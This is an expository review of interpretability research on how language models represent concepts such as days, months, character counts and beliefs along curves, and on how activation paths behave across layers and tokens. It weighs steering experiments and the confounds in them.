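Models also represent quantities with a beginning and an end, such as the number of characters in a line of text, along curves rather than single directions. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, explain this by the need to tell many values apart. If a model placed the counts from 1 to 150 along one direction, with enough space between neighbours to distinguish them despite noise, the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1. Large differences in length cause problems in a transformer, partly because normalisation removes them. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would avoid this but require 150 dimensions. A curve that twists through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors have similar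 lengths.

Modell and colleagues give another reason why a model might store a number along a curve. If a model stores a number z along one direction, the next matrix can only extract multiples of z. If the model stores both z and z², the next matrix can also extract z − z², which is largest in the middle, at z = ½. The points (z, z²) form a parabola, so storing z along this curve instead of a straight line lets the next matrix compute more functions of z.

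### How to fit a manifold

To fit a curve, a researcher first runs the model on many prompts for which the value of the concept is known. For the days of the week, these could be questions whose answer is Monday, others whose answer is Tuesday, and so on. The researcher then usually applies principal component analysis to reduce the activations from thousands of dimensions to a few dozen. Averaging the activations for each answer gives seven points, called centroids.

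The researcher then gives each centroid a coordinate, such as its angle around the ring or its place in the alphabet, and fits a cubic spline, a chain of cubic polynomials that join smoothly and pass through every centroid. The last polynomial can join the first to make a loop. For a concept with two coordinates, such as a position on a grid, a thin-plate spline fits a smooth surface through the centroids.

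A spline can pass through any set of points in any order, so the fit proves little. The evidence must come from how the model behaves at points on the curve, especially between the centroids.

### Where the shapes come from

Modell and colleagues start from a concept's own distances, such as the number of days between two dates. They assume that each value has a vector of length one, and that for nearby values the cosine similarity falls with the squared distance d:

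cosine ≈ 1 − ad²

The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length one is 2 − 2 × cosine, which here is about 2ad². A short step along the curve therefore has length of about √(2a) × d. The lengths of these steps add up, so distance along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept, even though the straight-line distance between points that are far apart may not be.

They tested this on text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole pieces of text. For dates, the distance along the curve had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between them. For the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 Small, the years were in the right order, but the distances between them did not match the gaps in time. The correlation rose to 0.99 when they replaced each year with the logarithm of the number of years between it and 2019, when GPT-2 was released. On that scale, the step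 from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The pattern is plausible, but they chose this scale after the simpler one had failed, so the high correlation is weaker evidence than it would be if they had chosen the scale in advance.

This theory assumes that similar values have similar vectors. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the shapes from the text that a model learns from. They work with word embeddings, older and simpler models that learn one vector per word from how often pairs of words occur near each other. If P_ij is the frequency with which words i and j occur together and P_i is the frequency of word i, the embeddings approximate the main eigenvectors of the matrix

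M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

An entry is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance would predict. Suppose the entry for two days of the week depends only on how many days apart they are. The eigenvectors are then waves that go round the week a whole number of times:

cos(2πnk/7) and sin(2πnk/7), for n = 1, 2, 3

The pair with n = 1 gives exactly the circle of the seven-day model. If the entries are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for days zero, one, two and three apart, the eigenvalues for the three pairs of waves are 1.29, 0.48 and 0.36. The size of each wave in the embedding is proportional to the square root of its eigenvalue, so the faster waves are 61% and 53% as large as the main circle. They add ripples in further dimensions, like those Modell and colleagues saw in three-dimensional plots. A sequence that does not wrap around, such as the years of a century,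 gives an open curve with ripples.

Karkada and colleagues found that months and years in Wikipedia roughly follow this symmetry, and that the predicted shapes resemble those in both word embeddings and large language models. They also removed every entry that pairs one month with another from the Wikipedia matrix. They left out "May", which has other meanings, and the embeddings of the other months still formed a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many words that are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", so the rest of the vocabulary contains enough information to place the months. A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

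The proofs apply to models that give each word one fixed vector. A large language model adjusts its vectors to the context, and when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the month vectors becomes more circular from layer to layer. The theory does not yet explain this change. It also explains only why a circle appears in the activations, not whether the circle affects the model's answers.

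### Steering from Monday to Thursday

The seven-day model shows why the shape matters for steering. If we move its input gradually from Monday (day 0) to Thursday (day 3), the answer should move from Wednesday through Thursday and Friday to Saturday.

Linear steering takes the straight line between the two points. Its midpoint is

½(h₀ + h₃) = (0.0495, 0.2169)

which has a length of only 0.22. The midpoint of the arc has the same angle, 77.1°, but a length of one. Both midpoints lie exactly between Tuesday and Wednesday, so both give a tie between Thursday and Friday.

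The difference appears when the model converts scores into probabilities. If we multiply the scores by 10 before the softmax, the model gives the right answer a probability of about 96% on ordinary inputs. At the midpoint of the arc, Thursday and Friday together have 99.9% of the probability. At the midpoint of the line, they together have 79%, and most of the rest goes to Wednesday and Saturday, the answers at the two ends. Thursday or Friday is the top answer along two thirds of the arc but only 29% of the line.

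The problem is worse when twelve months lie on a circle. The straight line from January to July passes through the centre, where every month has the same score, and the top answer changes from January to July, skipping the months between.

Normalisation would restore the midpoint to its usual length if the two coordinates were the whole residual stream. In a real model, the circle occupies a few dimensions out of thousands, so normalising the whole vector would usually change the circle's size very little.

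### Manifold steering in a language model

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions about days ("What day is four days after Monday?"), months, letters of the alphabet and ages. The number of questions per topic ranged from 48 for letters to 909 for ages. For each question, they took the residual stream at the last token in layer 28, a late layer, and reduced it to 64 principal components. They then fitted a spline, which they call the activation manifold, through the centroids.

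They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each question about days, they recorded the probability of each day, plus one number for all other tokens together, and averaged these lists over questions with the same answer. Taking the square root of every probability turns each list into a vector of length one, because the probabilities add up to one. The distance between two lists p and q is then

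√(½ Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

The behaviour manifold is a spline through these points. For days of the week it is also a loop, because when the model answers "Monday" it gives most of the remaining probability to Sunday and Tuesday.

Steering along a path meant replacing the model's activation with each of 50 points between two centroids and averaging the resulting probabilities over 16 questions. Along the activation manifold, probability moved from each day to the next in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle, tokens unrelated to days were sometimes more likely than any single day.

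The table compares the curved and straight paths. The first pair of columns gives the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the behaviour manifold. The second pair gives the steered outputs' distance from the behaviour manifold, added up along the path, so lower is better. The last pair, from a reverse test, shows how closely each path follows the activation manifold.

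| Task | Distance match, curved | Distance match, straight | Straying, curved | Straying, straight | Reverse test R², optimised path | Reverse test R², straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

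The near-perfect distance matches for letters and ages are weaker evidence of a shared shape than they seem. On any open curve with evenly spaced letters or ages, the distance along the curve between two of them grows with the number in between. Two such curves would therefore match even if they had quite different shapes.

On average, outputs strayed 2.8 times as far with linear steering as with manifold steering. Some of this difference may have little to do with curvature. The fitted curve passes exactly through the centroids of the days in between, and each centroid is an average of activations from questions with that answer, so we should expect the days to appear in order. A path of straight lines from one centroid to the next might do nearly as well. Linear steering also overwrote the whole residual stream at the last token, while manifold steering changed only the 64 components. A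 fairer comparison would restrict both methods to the same components.

The reverse test avoids some of these problems. Wurgaft and colleagues chose 20 points along the behaviour manifold and had an optimiser search for activations that produce those outputs. The search started on the straight line and did not use the activation manifold, although it could move only within 32 of the 64 components. In all four tasks, the optimised path ended closer to the activation manifold than the straight line was. In the months, letters and ages tasks, the optimiser also penalised activations whose length differed from the length expected from the endpoints, which may favour a bent path. The days task had no such penalty and the search worked about as well, so the penalty is probably not the main cause of the bend.

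In these tasks, the shapes of activations and behaviour are likely to match because the answer is the concept itself and the activations come from a late layer. Wurgaft and colleagues chose that layer so that the model would have finished computing the concept, and the remaining layers have little to do except turn it into a word. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of this research, calls the match striking because the two shapes need not have agreed, which is true in general but overlooks how likely these tasks make it.

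### Grids and a car on a hill

In another task, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words, such as "film" and "rain", to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama the words visited by a random walk of 2,048 steps. The model's activations formed a curved sheet with the layout of the grid. Llama had to learn this layout from the prompt, so training data about days or months cannot directly explain the geometry. Distances along the sheet had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the behaviour manifold, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet moved the prediction up or down the grid and left its column almost unchanged. A 9 × 9 cylinder gave similar results.

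They also trained a small model to predict the next picture in Mountain Car, a simple simulation in which a car rocks back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to get out. The model's encoder turns each picture into 64 numbers, and other parts use these numbers and the driver's action to draw the next picture. The encoder's activations follow a curve as the car changes position, but the curve folds back, so the activations for the car at the left wall are close to those for the car at the goal on the right.

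When Wurgaft and colleagues steered the encoder's activations along this curve, the predicted pictures showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. When they steered along a straight line between the same two positions, the car blurred and then jumped to the end. These pictures are good evidence because position is continuous and the researchers could see the result directly.

The accompanying numbers are harder to interpret. Distances along the activation and behaviour manifolds had a correlation of 0.99, against 0.06 for straight lines. But the researchers calculated "behaviour", a list of probabilities for the car's position, from the distances between an activation and the average activation for each position. The behaviour manifold is therefore partly a copy of the activation manifold. The same problem affects the reverse test, in which optimised paths were on average 0.29 from the activation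 manifold and straight ones 2.22.

### Counting characters in a line

Gurnee and colleagues went further than steering and traced how attention weights act on curves. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed width, such as old emails and source code. The model receives tokens without their lengths in characters, so to predict a line break it has to estimate the length of the current line, the width of earlier lines and the length of the next word. In their main example, the current line has 42 characters, the limit is 50 and the next word is "aluminum". The word and the space before it do not fit, so the model predicts a line break. When the next word is "tin" instead, the model writes it on the same line.

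The average activations after an early layer, taken separately for each count from 1 to 150, form a twisting curve. Six principal components account for 95% of its variance. A linear probe could also predict the count with an R² of 0.985, so an analyst who used only the probe might have concluded that the model stores the count along one direction.

The model uses this curve. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions it occupies, the model's predictions of line breaks became much worse, while its other predictions hardly changed. They could also change whether the model broke the line by replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count, using only the six components.

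The next step is to compare the count with the line's width, and here the shape of the curve becomes useful. Suppose that a count i and a width k both lie on a circle, at angles αi and αk. Their dot product is cos(α(k − i)), which is largest when the line is already full. If an attention head first rotates the count forward by ε characters, the dot product becomes

cos(α(k − i − ε))

This is largest when ε characters remain, whatever the line width. If the count and width were single numbers, their product would not determine how many characters remain. For example, 42 × 50 and 21 × 100 are both 2,100, but eight characters remain in the first case and 79 in the second.

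The real curves have more dimensions, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work this way. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between count and width vectors is at most about 0.25, and it peaks when the count equals the width. After multiplication by the query and key matrices of one head, the similarity rises to nearly 1 and peaks when the count is slightly below the width. The head then attends to the previous line break, which signals that the end of the line is near. The matrices of a random head in the same layer produce almost no pattern.

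This explanation needs both geometry and weights. In the activations alone, the two curves are only weakly related, and we can't see how the model compares them. The query–key product contains the comparison, but it is a very large matrix, and an analyst would not know what to look for in it without the curves.

One such head cannot measure the remaining space by itself, because its output is similar whether five or 17 characters are left. Gurnee and colleagues predicted other heads with different offsets, and found them. Their combined output distinguishes all the distances that matter. Later, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular sets of directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. In 91% of comparisons on real text, this boundary gave a higher score to a place that needed a line break than to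 one that didn't.

Attention heads also build the counting curve. In the first layer, each head's output lies close to a straight line, and only the sum of several heads' outputs is curved. A head estimates the count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens.

Because the researchers knew which heads do the counting, they tried new inputs that the shape of the curve alone would have given them no reason to test. In records of changes to computer code, some of these heads attend to "@@", a marker after which a line count may start again. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminium example without changing the length of the line, the model no longer predicted the line break properly. They tried 180 two-character sequences, and most had only a moderate effect. The few that caused serious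 errors mostly looked like code or separators.

Gurnee and colleagues do not explain how the model determines a single line width when earlier lines have different lengths, or how it handles long words made of several tokens.

### Training a model towards the ideal shape

Real curves are less regular than ideal ones. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked whether making the curves more regular would improve a model's answers. They trained LoRA adapters for Llama 3.1 8B to move its activations towards an ideal shape, without training on the answers.

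The original model correctly answered 36.3% of questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with gaps of up to 95 months. Training on geometry raised this to 73.3%, and ordinary training on the answers raised it to 71.9%. For line breaks, the ideal shape was a helix. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3 with training on geometry and to 4.6 with ordinary training.

Todd and colleagues based the circles they trained for the month questions on an earlier finding, rather than on the ring of twelve. Feucht and colleagues (2026) had found that Llama answers these questions by adding numbers in base ten. The model represents June as 6, adds 4, and tracks the numbers on circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps. The seven-day model uses a single rotation instead, although the answers can form a ring in both cases. A ring in a late layer therefore shows how a model represents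 its answer, but the model may have computed that answer using other shapes.

Todd and colleagues also copied the improved positions on these circles from the trained model into the original one. Accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, and copying the same number of random directions did no better. When they instead copied the 16 directions in which the two models differed most, they recovered most of the improvement. So training towards the ideal circles must have changed other things that the model needed.

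The same may be true of Zeng and Wang's experiment, in which training for more parallel directions improved inference.

### What sparse autoencoders do to a curve

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has fixed directions, so it has to cover a curve with straight pieces. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes three ways this can happen, and the seven-day circle can illustrate each of them.

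| Pattern | Latents for the seven-day circle |
|---|---|
| Shattering | Seven latents, one for each day |
| Compact capture | Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, of which each day needs at most two |
| Dilution | Several latents, each active on a few neighbouring days |

In tests on artificial data with known shapes, such as spheres and Möbius strips, Goodfire found all three patterns, depending on how many directions the autoencoder used. In real models, Goodfire found dilution. For example, one latent labeled "Cold weather and its effects" covers one end of a temperature curve, and a latent for extreme heat covers the other. Each label is accurate, but neither shows that the two latents belong to one scale.

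The character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku follow the same pattern. Gurnee and colleagues used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to find ten features that cover the curve. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. Two or three neighbouring features together locate any of the 150 counts quite accurately. But a feature description must list every interaction between a count feature and a width feature, while the geometric description needs only one rotation per head. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length a "complexity tax".

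Modell and colleagues suspect that curves also cause much of the feature splitting seen in larger autoencoders, because a larger dictionary can divide the same curve into smaller pieces.

The pieces can help researchers recover the curve. Goodfire's method records which latents are active on which activations, groups latents that tend to depend on each other, and examines the shape each group covers. This has revealed a range of curves and surfaces in Llama 3.1 8B without anyone specifying the concepts beforehand. But a group of related latents may not form a curve that the model uses, so each candidate still needs a test such as steering.

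The line-breaking study suggests that people will still have to do much of the analysis. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism with probes and interventions alone, but failed because they did not know which quantities to look for. Sparse features gave them the right starting points, but dozens of these features seemed vaguely related to line breaks. They could tell the features apart only after testing them on artificial text with known line widths.

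### Hand-picked concepts and the word "manifold"

Nearly all of the detailed evidence concerns concepts whose shape people knew in advance. Wurgaft and colleagues needed the right answer to each question to calculate centroids, and for letters and ages they also supplied the order. Only the angles for days and months came from the activations. Modell and colleagues say that their approach, which tests one proposed distance at a time, cannot scale to large numbers of concepts. They give emotions as an example of a concept for which a distance is hard to propose.

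This limits how far the results apply to steering in practice. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that linear steering often works badly, as it did on AxBench, because it ignores curvature. They may be right, but they did not test manifold steering on concepts like those in AxBench. They leave refusal, flattery and persuasion for future work, noting that such concepts would affect whole passages rather than the next token.

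The word "manifold" can also be too strong. In mathematics, a one-dimensional manifold is a continuous curve, but the days of the week give only seven centroids. Under Modell and colleagues' definitions, a concept with seven separate values is represented by seven separate points. Steering between two days shows that the model responds sensibly to the points in between, but in ordinary use it never has to represent a day between Monday and Tuesday. Other concepts may have no usable points in between. In Anthropic's experiment with blends of two countries, for example, the later layers switched abruptly from one country to the other.

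"Manifold" describes the car's position and the character count better than it describes the days of the week, because position and count take many closely spaced values in ordinary use. For the days, "seven points in a ring" describes the findings more accurately. Even for position and count, the curve describes averages, and individual activations scatter around it. Gurnee and colleagues' probes typically misjudged the number of characters by about five.

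## Trajectories across layers and tokens

As a language model processes a line of text, its activations move along the counting curve from one count to the next. Such a path is called a trajectory, and a transformer has two kinds. If a model with 40 layers processes 100 tokens, its residual stream vectors form a grid of 40 rows and 100 columns. A layer path follows one token's column through the 40 layers, and a token path follows one layer's row across the 100 tokens.

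### Fixed points in recurrent networks

Most of the tools for analysing paths were developed for an older design, the recurrent network. It keeps a single state vector h and updates it with the same function F for every token x:

hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ, xₜ)

A rule that updates a state over and over is a dynamical system. A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged, and it is an attractor if nearby states move towards it. In *Opening the Black Box* (2013), David Sussillo and Omri Barak used these ideas to analyse trained recurrent networks. An analyst searches numerically for states where F(h, 0) almost equals h, then replaces F near each one with a linear approximation:

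Δhₜ₊₁ ≈ J Δhₜ + K xₜ

Here Δh is the displacement from the fixed point, and J and K are the Jacobians of F with respect to the state and the input. If J has an eigenvalue λ between 0 and 1, a displacement along its eigenvector shrinks by a factor of λ with every token. The eigenvalues therefore show how long a word's effect lasts. After 175 words, the average length of a Yelp review, almost nothing is left of the first word's effect if λ is 0.9, 17% is left if λ is 0.99, and 84% is left if λ is 0.999.

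Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied the method to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They found about 500 approximate fixed points in each network, spread along a one-dimensional curve called a line attractor. Words such as "amazing" and "horrible" push the state in opposite directions along the curve, and neutral words barely move it. The slowest displacement lasts about 1,000 tokens, long enough for the network to keep a running tally over a whole review. Nearly all the networks worked this way, across four designs and three sets of reviews.

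The tally accounts for most of these networks' accuracy. A simple classifier that ignores word order classified 93.4% of Yelp reviews correctly, against 95.1% for an LSTM, a common recurrent design. On IMDB film reviews, the simple classifier did better than all four networks. However, the linear approximation can't replace the network, because its error is about 10% for a single step and the errors accumulate until its path diverges from the network's.

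Adding up the sentiment of individual words can't explain how a network handles "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied this in a network trained on artificial sentences, where "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" reversed the meaning of the next four. This network also had a line attractor, along with faster-decaying directions for the short-lived effects of the two modifiers.

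The network has to keep more numbers when there are more categories. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), the attractors for N categories form a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, which is a line segment for two categories, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

### Why transformers are different

These tools transfer only partly to transformers. Each layer along a layer path applies a different function, so there is no single F whose fixed points an analyst could look for. The next layer may move a point that the current one leaves in place.

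Along a token path, the weights stay the same, but each point is computed from the vectors at the layer below, not from the previous point. For example, the layer-20 vector for the 51st token depends on the layer-19 vectors for the first 51 tokens. Changing the layer-20 vector for the 50th token can therefore affect the 51st token's vectors only from layer 21 onward, unless the change also alters which token the model writes. Two texts can also have the same vector at one layer for one token but different vectors for the next, even if the next token is the same, because attention also reads earlier positions, which differ between the texts.

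*The Geometry of Thought* (2026) acknowledges this dependence on earlier tokens, but argues that we can still measure and compare the shapes of the paths. That is reasonable as long as we don't assume the path is a mechanism. A recurrent network's state vector contains everything it remembers, whereas a transformer's memory consists of all the keys and values computed so far, and grows with every token.

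### Beliefs as points

Another approach starts from what any good predictor must track. For example, a process might have two hidden states. At each step it emits a token, A or B, and then stays in its state with probability 0.9 or switches to the other. The probability of A is 0.8 in state one and 0.2 in state two. An observer sees only the tokens, and its belief b is the probability that the process is now in state one.

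The belief starts at 0.50. After one A, Bayes' rule raises it to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.80. The process may then switch, so the belief about the state that will emit the next token is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74. A second A raises it to 0.84.

| Tokens so far | Belief in state one | Probability that the next token is A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| A, A | 0.84 | 0.70 |
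| A, A, A | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| A, A, B | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| B, A, A | 0.77 | 0.66 |

An endless run of As moves the belief towards 0.87, which is a fixed point of the update for A. The order of the tokens matters, since recent ones are better evidence about the current state. If the state never switched, order would not matter, because each A would add ln 4 to the log-odds, ln(b / (1 − b)), and each B would subtract it, the same kind of tally as in the sentiment networks. The chance of a switch shrinks the log-odds towards zero at each step, so earlier tokens count for less.

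For any number of hidden states, the belief is a list of probabilities η, and the update for token x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x and moving from one state to another. In the example, T⁽ᴬ⁾ = [0.72, 0.08; 0.02, 0.18]. The beliefs that different texts can produce are points in a simplex, and this set of points is called the belief-state geometry. The hypothesis is that a network trained to predict the next token will arrange its activations in the same pattern.

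The two-state process would be a poor test of this hypothesis. The probability that the next token is A is 0.2 + 0.6b, so a network that stored only its next-token prediction would show the same geometry as one that stored the belief.

### Belief-state geometry in trained transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on processes with three to five hidden states. For a three-state process called Mess3, the theory predicts a fractal inside a triangle, because the same few updates keep mapping the set of beliefs into smaller copies of itself. Linear regression was used to predict the correct belief from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream, and the predicted beliefs closely matched the fractal.

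A regression with this many inputs might produce the expected shape by accident, so they ran several controls. The pattern appeared gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the texts, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

In a second process, different beliefs can lead to the same next-token prediction. The process emits bits in groups of three. The first two are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. When an observer knows that a group has just begun, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the observer still has to remember the first bit because it affects the third. In the transformer, distances between representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances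 between next-token predictions.

This belief geometry wasn't present in any single layer, and the regression found it only when given all the layers at once. That fits the theory, since a distinction that doesn't affect the next token can disappear before the final layer. But using all the layers also gives the regression several times as many inputs, so this result is a little weaker than the one for Mess3. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. They also point out that a hand-built transformer solves the second task without a linear representation of belief, so the theory doesn't imply the linearity they found in trained networks.

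Later studies have extended the theory. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains that distance should be meaningful in these spaces because two texts with nearby belief vectors must lead to similar predictions about the whole future. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) applies the approach to agents that interact. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports that small models track log-odds, but that the theory of an ideal learner doesn't predict how well they will handle sequences left out of training.

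*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested open-source language models that encounter such a process only in their prompt. A linear map could recover the belief from the residual stream, and changing the belief there changed the next prediction. But next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief, as in the two-state example, so the intervention may have worked only through the part of the belief that determines those probabilities, a limitation stated in the paper.

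There is much less evidence from ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched for groups of latents whose directions form a simplex. It warns that latents can also form a simplex by covering neighbouring ranges of a single variable, just as several latents can cover one curve. Only one group had support from both prediction and intervention.

### How Llama responds to a change in the evidence

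In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) tracked how a belief changed in Llama 3.2 1B by giving it a long list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. The activations for different means formed one curve, and those for different standard deviations formed another.

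They then drew 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300 and switched without warning to a mean of 700, keeping the standard deviation at 100. The mean of the model's predictions moved quickly to 700. Their standard deviation rose at first and took about 300 tokens to return to 100. In activation space, the path left the region for the first distribution, passed through states of high uncertainty and settled in the region for the second.

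Sarfati and colleagues report that the model adapts much faster than an ideal Bayesian observer, but their observer assumes that the distribution never changes, so it averages all the numbers together. By their formulas, it would still expect a mean of 392 and a standard deviation of 196 after 300 numbers from the new distribution. An observer who knew both distributions and expected a switch about once in 1,000 numbers would be 75% sure of the switch after a single 700 and almost certain after a second. So the comparison mostly shows that Llama doesn't treat the list as a sample from one fixed distribution. When the list switched back and forth several times, the model adapted faster each time, as expected if it were learning that switches happen.

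The researchers also tried to set the model's belief directly, by moving activations from the region for 300 towards the region for 700. Moving them in a straight line made the predictions too spread out at the halfway point, while following the fitted curve kept the spread closer to 100, in line with the results for months and ages. But the model's predictions also spread widely along its own path after a switch. The wide spread therefore shows that straight-line steering failed to produce the confident belief in 500 that the researchers wanted, but it doesn't show that the activations were unnatural.

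Linear probes distinguished nine means with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 did worse on pairs further along the curve, so no single direction represents a higher mean along the whole curve. These results concern lists of numbers, and Sarfati and colleagues say such continuous quantities are harder to find in ordinary language.

### Straighter paths

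A simpler property of a token path is how sharply it bends. If xₖ is the residual stream vector for token k at some layer, the step to the next token is vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ, and the curvature is the angle between two consecutive steps:

cₖ = arccos(vₖ · vₖ₊₁ / (|vₖ| |vₖ₊₁|))

On a straight path, the angle between consecutive steps is zero. In a space with many dimensions, a random walk has angles of about 90°. If the points themselves are unrelated, the typical angle is 120°, because each step moves towards a point and the next step moves away from it. So a path with angles of 100° is straighter than a series of unrelated points.

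Studies of vision found that the brain represents successive frames of a video along a straighter path than the pixels follow. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023) found similar straightening in the middle layers of language models. They proposed that a straight path helps a model predict the next token by extending the line.

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, tested when paths straighten in Gemma 2 27B. Straightening was strongest in layers 15 to 25 and much weaker when they shuffled the words. They also gave the model random walks on a 6 × 6 grid of unrelated words. With a longer context, the model favoured valid next words more strongly, and its paths through new sequences became straighter. The two measures correlated at 0.87, but over only five context lengths, and anything else that increases with context length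 would give a similar figure.

The pattern did not hold when the model answered questions after seeing a few examples, such as a country followed by its capital. The path through the fixed text between question and answer became straighter with each example, but the path through the answer did not, even though the analysis included only correct answers. In riddles, the path through the answer became less straight. A straight path therefore seems to accompany text that continues a familiar pattern, and a model can compute a correct answer without a straight path.

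In *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026) tested whether curvature affects the output. They measured the output's entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, entropy tended to be higher when the path bent more sharply, but the correlation peaked at about 0.15, so curvature accounted for at most about 2% of the variation in entropy.

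Their interventions are more informative. They added small vectors to a middle-layer activation and recorded the changes in curvature and entropy. The two changes were unrelated when the vectors pointed in random directions or in the directions in which activations vary most across texts. When the vectors lay in the plane of the last two steps, entropy reliably rose with curvature. This held after adjusting for the size of the change in curvature.

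Curvature itself may still not be the cause, because moving an activation within that plane also changes how similar it is to the activations for the previous tokens. That could change what later layers compute from it. King and colleagues also trained small models with a penalty on curvature. Entropy fell slightly, and the models predicted text about as well as before.

*Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) found that the path across layers and the path across tokens both straightened briefly at the last word of a sentence. The largest token-to-token step came at the start of the next sentence, where the model's predictions were also least accurate.

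### Paths during reasoning

Reasoning models produce long token paths, and several studies test whether the shape of a path predicts if the answer will be right. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) trained a classifier to do this using the path for the first 20% of each response. On questions not used for training, it ranked a correct response above an incorrect one with probability 0.88, 0.77 and 0.88 for models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. But there were only 86 questions, with three responses each, and for most questions the responses were all right or all wrong. The classifier could therefore do well by recognising hard questions, without detecting when a particular line of reasoning goes wrong.

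*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) separately measured how much hidden states change between tokens and between layers. In a reasoning model, both changes tended to be larger in correct responses than in incorrect ones. The difference in token-to-token changes appeared across many of the higher layers, mostly near the end of the response, while the difference in layer-to-layer changes appeared at a few specific depths. A model without reasoning training showed little difference between correct and incorrect responses on either measure.

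Length is a serious confound in such studies because harder problems lead to longer responses, and many measures of a path depend on its length. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) removed the part of each measure that length could predict. The remaining link between difficulty and geometry distinguished reasoning models from matched models without reasoning training, most clearly in competitive programming, where the link was strongest.

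The main practical result comes from *Geometry of Divergence* (2026), which studied multi-turn tasks. In failed attempts, the path tended to reverse direction or settle too early. Using these signs to decide when a model should reason for longer raised success on τ-Bench, a test of tool use, from 24.1% to 39.6% and lowered token costs by 11.2%. The signs are therefore useful for warning of failure, whether or not they are related to its cause.

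*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) uses larger steps, from one sentence to the next, and models about 40,000 of them as a random process. It drops very small steps to make the paths cleaner, which may make them look more orderly than they are.

### Orderly curves from random walks

Papers on trajectories usually include a plot of the path along its first two or three principal components. These plots can be misleading, because principal component analysis turns even a random walk into a smooth curve. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) shows that if a random walk has n steps in a space with many dimensions, its position along component k at step t is proportional to

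cos(πkt/n)

The first component moves steadily from one end to the other, while the second moves out and back. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. Other pairs of components give loops and waves known as Lissajous curves. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these formulas closely.

Random walks also look low-dimensional. The share of their variance in principal component k is about 6/(π²k²), so the first component has 61%, the second 15% and the first six together 91%. Six components capture 95% of the variance for the counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is only slightly more, so the evidence for that curve comes mainly from the interventions.

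*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applies this caution to its own plots of how models change during training. A random walk can also produce a path that turns, so a turn alone does not show that the model has changed course. The paper treats the turn as meaningful only because the model's loss on unusual inputs shows the same trend.

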